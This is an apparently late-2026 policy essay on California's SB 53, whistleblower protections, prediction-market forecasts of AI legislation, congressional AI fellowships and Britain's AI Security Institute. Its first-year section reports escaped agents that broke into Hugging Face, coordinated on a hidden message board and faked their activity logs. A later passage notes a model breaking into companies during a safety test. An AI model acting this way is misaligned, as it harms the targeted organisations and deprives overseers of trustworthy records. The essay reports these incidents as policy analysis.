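SB 53 requires a company to have a threshold policy and follow it, but sets no minimum for what the policy must achieve. A company could set its thresholds very high, promise weak safeguards and still comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the Act against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It criticizes the Act for making companies disclose what they intend to do without requiring anyone to confirm that they can do it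 or have done it.

A test of this objection came on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version has a safety roadmap, risk reports and a procedure for outside review, and it separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own commitments.

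METR had anticipated this problem in 2023. It suggested that a policy could let a company continue if other developers' progress created an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted its alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the company would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic removed the trigger instead of invoking an exception, so it did not have to make that declaration.

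Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary, and in December 2025 it published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises outside the document that the state enforces. If the scaling policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification. It published both on the day of the change, and it lists three further versions by 26 May. No clause in SB 53 lets the state reject a justification or require the old policy to remain in force.

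Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some also decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

That conclusion is too strong for promises covered by the Act, because a framework binds the company until the company changes it. Suppose a large developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test because a rival is about to launch. The Attorney General can sue over this in 2026, whereas in 2023 the developer would have faced criticism. The ban on misleading statements also covers more than the framework, so a company can break the law by describing its voluntary policy dishonestly. Companies must also publicly justify changes to their frameworks, which lets employees, customers and legislators respond.

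Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". It also wrongly claims that the catastrophic risk standard creates a duty of care for courts to evaluate. The Act's findings mention the need for "due care", but no operative clause requires it.

Publication could still raise standards over time. METR expected outsiders to compare companies' policies, criticise the weak ones and eventually demand more than developers had imposed on themselves. SB 53 helps by requiring companies to explain how they incorporate the industry's best practices. But enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because they can be penalised for breaking specific commitments. xAI's short, general framework shows that the law permits this. So far the clearest improvement has come from the Illinois legislature,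 which added an audit requirement.

### Whistleblowers

Because nobody inspects the companies regularly, the state depends heavily on employees to report problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act protects two overlapping groups. Under California's general employment law, any employee may report a suspected violation of SB 53. "Covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

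For example, a product engineer who learns that the company skipped a promised test can report it. If the company ran every test but the engineer still thinks the model could cause a catastrophe, the Act may not protect the report, depending on how broadly a court interprets "covered". The institute thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

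SB 53 gives covered employees some useful protections. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates on each complaint and normally inform its directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the complaint contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the complaint.

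San Francisco Public Press found that late amendments had removed the bill's protection from retaliation for contractors, advisers and board members. Federal aviation, car and railway laws protect contractors, and Newsom's experts had recommended that the AI law do the same. The omission matters because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find dangerous behaviour. The institute adds that outside evaluators aren't protected either.

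The newsroom's comparison is wrong, though, to list SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The Act requires actual injury for some reportable incidents, but a covered employee may warn of a catastrophic danger in advance and needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. She overstated the proof required, but the high threshold may still discourage people from reporting. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York protects reports of significant danger to a single person.

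Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the laboratories' fear of losing trade secrets. That fear is a reason to limit where confidential information can go, but not to leave contractors at risk of losing work for reporting a danger privately to the Attorney General.

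The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A lawsuit may be a greater deterrent, but lawyers disagree about what an employee could win. The institute expects damages to be available. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts expensive litigation over remedies.

### The first year in force

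In January 2026, the institute could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. SB 53's first serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53's text mostly supports him, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is less clear-cut, because faking logs can defeat monitoring and a cybersecurity test is not obviously "designed to elicit" that behaviour. The state would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

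Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has a good case, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request whenever this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed the hack and let METR and Redwood Research investigate on terms it set. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A legal audit duty could have allowed an outsider to assess both.

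At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, but no fine or lawsuit under the Act had become public by early December. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want the legislature to strengthen SB 53.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study from November (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), looks at how the state should put the law into practice. It explains the reasoning behind each part of the Act and the trade-offs officials face, including which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The study is a guide for officials and does not measure companies' compliance, so it does not answer Bauer-Kahan's question.

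The authors see SB 53 as a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. This overstates the Act, which gives no agency an explicit power to test a model or inspect a laboratory.

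Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Michael Chen works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

California has started to build the verification that SB 53 lacks. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* describes a new system for certifying independent AI auditors, though its registry need not be fully operating until 2029. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General to report on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will combine and anonymise the information, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.

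## How expectations of regulation have changed

In 2022, few people in AI safety expected a government to pass anything like SB 53. Many thought officials would ignore the danger from advanced AI or respond with rules that made it worse. Their expectations have changed several times since, usually after events few of them had predicted.

| Period | Common expectation | What tested it | Revision |
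|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Governments would do nothing useful | Official interest after ChatGPT | Many advocates began working on laws |
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Binding rules might come soon | The SB 1047 veto | Narrower bills, based on disclosure |
| Late 2024 through 2025 | Washington would do little except obstruct the states | The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium; SB 53 | State laws as a foundation |
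| 2026 | A strong federal law was within reach | Senate talks stalled in September | Hopes moved to the next Congress and to California |

Nobody surveyed the community year by year, and forum posts over-represent people with strong views, so these are common positions rather than averages.

### Before 2023

In October 2022, Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, probably wouldn't change much. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) treats the COVID pandemic as a practice run. Early in 2021, Soares had urged effective altruists to get governments to act sensibly on biological risk. One test was whether countries would ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Only a few researchers wanted this work, and the public often paid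 for it, yet governments kept funding it even after the pandemic had killed millions. Soares expected an AI accident to achieve even less because AI has enormous commercial interests behind it.

Several readers thought he had generalised from one failure. They pointed out that governments had acted on the Y2K computer bug, loose nuclear material in the former Soviet Union and the September 11 attacks. A British commenter had found it surprisingly easy to influence pandemic policy. Another commenter, with experience of institutional reform, wrote that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law and expect to fail several times first. The same commenter cited Sam Bankman-Fried's political donations and the launch of his Future Fund as evidence of growing influence. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, went bankrupt that November.

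In June 2022, the forum writer lc argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* (lc, 2022) that a disaster would lead to regulation. lc's example was the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did not conclusively kill anyone but which lc credits with letting activists make new American reactors too expensive to build. In lc's view, people could blame an AI system's owner for a disaster, as they could a reactor's, whereas a pandemic seems natural. After an AI disaster on the scale of COVID, lc expected the company responsible to close its AI research and Congress to create a regulator like the one for medicines.

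Rob Bensinger replied that an accident might just as easily speed up AI development as slow it down. Someone else feared that Congress would write rules that made sense to its members but accidentally outlawed promising safety work. One reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought that small accidents were more likely and would not bring it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) challenged the wider assumption that nobody should even try to slow AI down. She quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who believed regulation "would fail" because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to turn AI researchers against the safety community. Grace answered that countries often restrain valuable technologies. For example, the United States banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the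 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

She was not worried that regulators knew little about AI, because uninformed rules still slow things down, just as obstructing a car takes much less understanding than making it run. That argument is reasonable for someone who only wants delay, though her vaccine example shows how much harm clumsy caution can do. But it doesn't work for the laws that advocates later wrote, because those require officials to recognise an inadequate safety framework.

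Grace also questioned the claim that a country which regulated AI would simply lose a race. In one of her models, two players have ten units each and building AI costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a probability p that both players lose everything. Otherwise a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. If your opponent holds back, building is worth

−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p,

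which is better than holding back only if p is below 45%. If your opponent builds, you lose ten units by holding back and 1 + 10p by building, so building is better as long as p is below 90%. Grace used p = 50%, which means each player should copy the other. The numbers are invented, as she says, but they show that restraint can be stable if each side trusts the other to hold back. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would still want to race.

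A reviewer on the Alignment Forum later ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022. The reviewer also worried that public campaigning would make it harder for the community to reason honestly about slowing AI down.

### The opening of 2023

ChatGPT had come out three weeks before Grace's essay, and within months governments were asking for advice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories also wanted dedicated regulators, audits and liability for harm. No major laboratory paused, but by November President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and Britain had held a summit on AI safety.

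This was much more than Soares had led people to expect, and it happened without a disaster. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had threatened some users that February. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who took the episode as evidence that there would be no warning shots, because a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible has happened yet, people disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug that the company can patch.

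The Senate held three briefings for all its members and nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 and 2024, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. But Congress passed no binding law on frontier developers, so SB 1047 became the main American test of whether lawmakers' interest in AI would lead to legislation.

### Forecasts of the veto and of later laws

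Forecasts about SB 1047 are better documented than those about most AI bills. On 20 September 2024, nine days before the veto, traders in Manifold's market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and the bill becoming law without a signature at 6%. Manifold users bet mostly with play money.

Earlier estimates of the chance of a veto had been closer to 50%. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, forum writer Akash asked why the estimates were so high when the governor vetoed only about 15% of bills. One reply was that Newsom wanted to be president, that he would be blamed personally if he didn't veto the bill, and that big technology companies and national Democrats mattered more to him than to state legislators.

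A simple way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and what happened, which is 1 for a veto. Lower scores are better:

- 77%: (1 − 0.77)² ≈ 0.05
- 50%: (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25
- 15%: (1 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.72

The people who considered Newsom's situation predicted the outcome better than anyone who relied on how the average bill fares. But one veto can't test calibration, which means that events given a 77% chance happen about 77% of the time.

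Some of the other records are weak evidence of what people expected. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) attracted 118 forecasters and shows a final probability of 1%, but the question closed the day after the veto, so that figure mostly reflects news of the veto. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* (2024) reports that Polymarket traders exchanged $554,000 on the bill. That volume indicates how interested people were, but not which outcome they expected.

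A few other prediction-market prices can be compared with what happened. The June 2025 prices appeared beside Manifold's question *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, and a commenter on Soares's post gave the 2022 price.

| Question | Date of price | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prominent event makes mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 | October 2022 | 7% | The deadline has not passed |
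| A New York AI safety bill in 2025 | June 2025 | 24% | The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June; the governor signed it in December |
| Licences to train large models in the US or California before 2026 | June 2025 | 21% | No |
| Texas HB 1709, known as TRAIGA, becomes law in 2025 | June 2025 | 3% | HB 1709 failed, but another bill with the same short title became law |

The Texas price was right about the bill number but badly wrong about the policy. The 7% now looks far too low, since many leading researchers signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023, though whether an "event" caused that is debatable. The New York traders seem to have been too pessimistic, and the price on licences was, if anything, too high. These forecasts are too few and their questions too varied to show whether the community is usually too hopeful about legislation.

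Amodei's statement that the veto was nearly certain doesn't add to the record, because he made it two years afterwards.

### Lower hopes in 2024 and 2025

More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September 2024 to urge him to sign SB 1047, and over 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*. The same post asked supporters to say publicly why the veto disappointed them. That summer, Mowshowitz had called SB 1047 the best light-touch bill anyone would ever get. After the veto, he opened *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* with "It's over" and conceded only that the effort might revive one day.

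Events in Washington seemed to confirm the pessimism. President Trump rescinded the Biden order, and the House voted for the moratorium on state AI laws. Many advocates now hoped mainly to keep Congress from making things worse. In December 2025, Sanders still complained in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that Congress, the media and the public paid far too little attention to AI.

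The pessimists were partly wrong. The Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously, and LexisNexis' *CA's New AI Safety Law & More* (2025) noted that Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. But advocates had lowered their demands, so SB 53 is weak evidence that Newsom had changed his mind about stricter rules. No American state has yet enacted SB 1047's duty of care, so Mowshowitz's prediction about light-touch bills has not clearly failed.

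### The revival of 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed expectations of regulation faster than any bill had. The White House asked the company not to give more customers access, although it had no legal power to require this. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that "nothing spurs Congress into action like a crisis" and thought this might be one. But the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in the same issue that advocates who sought publicity had started a political dynamic they could no longer control.

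By late May advocates were demanding more. After the Illinois House passed its bill, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that advocates would not accept "a weak deal on federal preemption", because stronger state laws gave them more bargaining power. Hashim predicted that any federal deal would now need outside audits. The Great American AI Act draft, published about a week later, included them. The Illinois bill may have had little to do with this, since Representative Trahan had listed audits among the points of bipartisan agreement that same month.

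Alarm about AI then grew over the summer. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on 30 July, after an announcement by Anthropic, Trahan said an AI model had broken into real companies during a safety test "for the second time this month". In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Meanwhile, senators were negotiating a bill that would make companies show they were taking reasonable precautions, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

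On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election. By early December, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law.

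### What moved the sponsors

The sponsors' statements and the dates support a narrower claim than that these events caused the 2026 bills.

Trahan gives the clearest account of her reasons. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Congress must act now on AI*, she described Mythos and the lack of any federal law on frontier models, then wrote, "After Mythos, I went to work trying to change that." She began negotiating with Representative Obernolte, and by about the start of May she was telling reporters she was hopeful of a deal, which fits her explanation. She had other reasons, including the closure of a clothing factory in her district and the fear that AI would destroy more jobs. She had also proposed transparency rules for social media companies years earlier. When Hendrix (2026) asked her in an interview for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* what had won her over on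 preemption, she said she would accept it only in exchange for "the strongest possible federal standard".

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, had been looking for a Democratic partner for months, so Mythos doesn't explain his part. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists national uniformity among the reasons the two sponsors gave in their joint article. The model's announcement does help explain why his bill became bipartisan, but it didn't persuade every Democrat. In late April Representative Sam Liccardo withdrew his support for Obernolte's bill because he thought its safety standards were too weak to justify displacing state laws.

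The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published its original draft in June, before the July incidents. Trahan used the incidents to argue for the bill, which she had already introduced. WestfordCAT's *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches* (2026) reproduces her 30 July statement, in which she said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." She had used the same phrase about the honour system in May.

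Some senators had also acted well before Mythos. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their AI Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025, according to Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). They became able to press congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, amid what Solender called a panic in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Coxon's resignation probably didn't start the Senate talks either, since a bill was close to introduction the same week.

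### Do accidents lead to laws?

So far, the evidence from 2026 fits the view of the reader who told lc that small accidents would not bring strong regulation. The July break-ins killed nobody and led to demands for hearings, an investigation in California and many statements, but no new federal law. Illinois had already signed its audit requirement on 6 July. Lc's larger prediction, about a disaster with mass casualties, remains untested. Soares was wrong if he meant that governments would do nothing, but he mainly doubted that they would do enough, and that doubt is still defensible.

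*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2026 that argues for MIRI's position, helps explain the weak response. According to the post, an event leads to effective action only if it happens early enough and is vivid, sudden and surprising. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. The post contrasts the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying, with attacks on Ukraine's power grid that were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression abroad.

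By these criteria, the July break-ins were easy to attribute to AI, but their effects were hard for the public to feel. The post also predicts that cyberattacks will make people want more AI for defence. Trahan's article supports this, since she wanted developers to give open-source maintainers access to frontier models. A policy was at least available. Bullock points out that the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53.

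Trahan treated the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that Congress had to act, while a California official decided that the break-in fell below the threshold for an incident report.

Officials responded fastest where they already had legal powers. The Trump administration restricted Fable 5 under export law two months after the Mythos announcement, and the European Commission questioned developers within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Three Mile Island fits this pattern, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed in 1979 and could tighten its rules without waiting for Congress. This supports Bullock's case for passing a legal framework early rather than waiting. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, argues that a non-catastrophic display of misalignment now looks more likely than early safety writers assumed, yet almost nobody has planned what to do after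 one.

### How the same terms became unacceptable

The change in expectations shows most clearly in arguments about preemption. In July, Bullock considered it "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to replace state laws on catastrophic risk, one for one, with strong federal versions. He expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support the June draft, or at least stop opposing it, if its preemption clause clearly covered only those state laws.

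On 16 September a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), that cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. The coalition asked for mandatory standards set by the government, independent evaluations, and a federal floor that let states add stricter rules. It called these demands a minimum. The FRONTIER Act arguably meets the first two but not the third, because of its preemption clause. Public Knowledge signed the letter although, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it had endorsed the FRONTIER Act in the summer. It may still support the bill, since a group can ask negotiators for more than it would accept.

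In October Hashim called Anthropic's leaked draft too weak, partly because of its timing. He pointed out that the FRONTIER Act was written when AI safety had much less political attention, and he thought a new federal bill should be stronger after the summer's incidents and employees' warnings. He said most of the draft's preemption resembled the FRONTIER Act's. But many of the draft's critics would have disliked its rules on evaluators and blocking orders in July too.

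The invented numbers used earlier for preemption show why a change in expectations can reverse a verdict on the same text. Suppose again that a strong federal law is worth 10, and that a weak one is worth −1 because it displaces state laws. Let q be the chance of getting the strong law by waiting, and p the chance that the weak law later gives way to it. Supporting the weak law makes sense if

11p − 1 > 10q, or p > (1 + 10q) / 11.

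An advocate who puts q at 10% should accept the weak law if p is above 18%. If a summer of incidents raises q to 50%, p has to be above 55%, because the alternative to the bill now looks much better even though the bill hasn't changed.

The risk is that q rises with the headlines and then falls again. Senators' talks stalled less than two weeks after the coalition stated its minimum demands, though there is no evidence that the demands were the reason. Public support is not the obstacle, since 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI in a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In October, Hashim had written that stronger state laws were "imminent". California legislators introduced several on 7 December, but none can pass before 2027.

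## Placing and funding technical advisers in government

Few members of Congress have anyone on their personal staff who could judge whether a compute threshold is set at the right level. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in the newsletter Transformer that apparently no aide employed directly by a House member worked only on AI. Technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, whose briefings each member's aides adapt to the member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff, so when the majority changes, the other party gets to choose most of these experts.

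Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill on AI incident reporting, is recruiting a full-time AI fellow himself. He doesn't sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, so he has less access to those committees' experts. Other offices can host a fellow whose salary somebody else pays, and funders worried about AI have paid for many of these fellows.

### From the grant to the office

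The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the main programme of this kind. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had recruited staff for a Georgetown University think tank and found it risky to hire technical people with no policy experience. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that there were few programmes he could send them to for training. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, incubated his fellowship before it became a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellowship.

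Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's terms for the group that starts in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. They apply to one of three tracks: Congress, the executive branch or think tanks.

| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term | Possible hosts |
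|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | All three tracks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months | All three tracks |

Horizon adds $17,000 for benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow can therefore cost Horizon $153,000 in the first year, excluding training.

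From January to March, Horizon fellows train part-time and online. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then meet policy specialists during a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. They usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host office directs their work.

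A fellow can then do much the same work as other staff. Suppose a senator's office receives a draft bill that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The fellow might write a memo explaining that several leading models fall below that threshold, suggest adding a criterion based on research spending, and help the Senate's drafting lawyers with the wording. The senator decides whether to adopt the suggestion, but may have nobody else who would have noticed the problem.

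In its January job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in training for 2026. By July it counted over 100 fellows and alumni. It also reports that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles.

That figure is impressive but doesn't measure how many stay in government, because policy roles can include jobs at think tanks. Some fellows would also have found such jobs without Horizon. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a Founders Pledge charity evaluation that recommends donating to Horizon, offers some evidence on this. The evaluators interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. These few interviews can't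 show what the fellows would have done without the fellowship, and the evaluators had no comparison group of rejected applicants.

In 2026 Horizon added a faster programme to place experienced people in executive branch offices to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows, which is well above the top of the general federal pay scale. In 2023 Zwetsloot wanted to avoid paying fellows so much that they would later refuse a government salary. Horizon now accepts more of that risk to get experts into offices quickly.

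Horizon has counterparts in the US and Europe. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists placed in House and Senate offices for 2026, working on subjects from AI to energy. Open Philanthropy gave Training for Good $461,069 for its running costs and an EU technology policy fellowship.

### The Politico investigation

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), an article in Fortune, summarises an October 2023 Politico investigation of Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were preparing AI legislation with Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard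 Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Politico documented where the fellows worked and who paid them. It inferred their influence from their positions and from their ties to a network that wanted Washington to concentrate on long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from rules on present harms. Lazzaro went further and wrote that the funder was "covertly" wielding influence. Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, though someone who met a fellow in a senator's office might not have known who paid the salary.

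Critics also saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, told Politico that limits on who could work on risky AI would favour the companies already leading the field.

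Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would put special costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, giving smaller developers an advantage. One of its grantmakers later wrote that organisations it funds regularly propose policies opposed by nearly all frontier developers. SB 1047 partly supports this defence, since safety groups sponsored the bill and OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it. But the defence is only about the policies, and an adviser can have a conflict of interest even while giving good advice.

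The criticism continued after Horizon grew. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write the industry's rules. That doesn't describe most of Horizon's work, because Horizon isn't an AI company and many fellows come from other fields. Stretton's objection is stronger against donors, because the same donor can pay for an adviser in a senator's office and a campaign group that lobbies the senator on the same bill.

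Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies.

Horizon responds that it doesn't take policy positions or select fellows for their ideology, and that the host office controls their work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. He also said some former AI company employees were quite critical of those companies because of what they had seen there.

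Horizon says it has many donors, but outsiders can only partly check how independent those donors are of each other. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page based on tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage funds for individual donors. The filings don't name those donors, so the original source of almost half the money isn't publicly known.

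### Do fellows share their funders' views?

By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation.

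The essays are better evidence than an anonymous source, because anyone can read them, but they don't show how common such views are. Both parties hosted fellows, which shows that both found them useful. This is weaker evidence of what the fellows believe, since a Republican and a Democrat who both worry about China may want the same adviser.

Fellows have also worked on subjects far from catastrophic risk. Zwetsloot mentioned one who helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks, and others who studied technology infrastructure in Africa or how to audit AI tools for equity. A funder can still influence policy without giving anyone instructions. If people who worry about catastrophic AI are more likely to hear of the fellowship and apply, they will be over-represented even if the selectors are neutral. An anonymous survey of all fellows, before and after their placements, would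 show whether they are over-represented and whether the programme changes fellows' views.

### Britain's taskforce and the AI Security Institute

In Britain, safety researchers took jobs in a new government body instead of waiting for offices to host them. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just written a Financial Times essay urging a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". He recruited researchers including Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, and Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the advisory board. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the November 2023 summit and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

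Conflicts of interest arose there too, because Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. The government said he had agreed to measures to manage them. Public employment makes such conflicts easier to control, because civil service rules apply and ministers answer to Parliament for the organisation's work. It also gives researchers a budget and colleagues, which a lone fellow in a senator's office doesn't have.

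Developers give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. Staff test how well a model can help with a cyberattack or dangerous biological work, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. They tell the developer about weaknesses so that it can fix them, brief ministers and security officials, and publish some of the results. Legislators can then cite government measurements instead of a company's claims or a campaigner's predictions.

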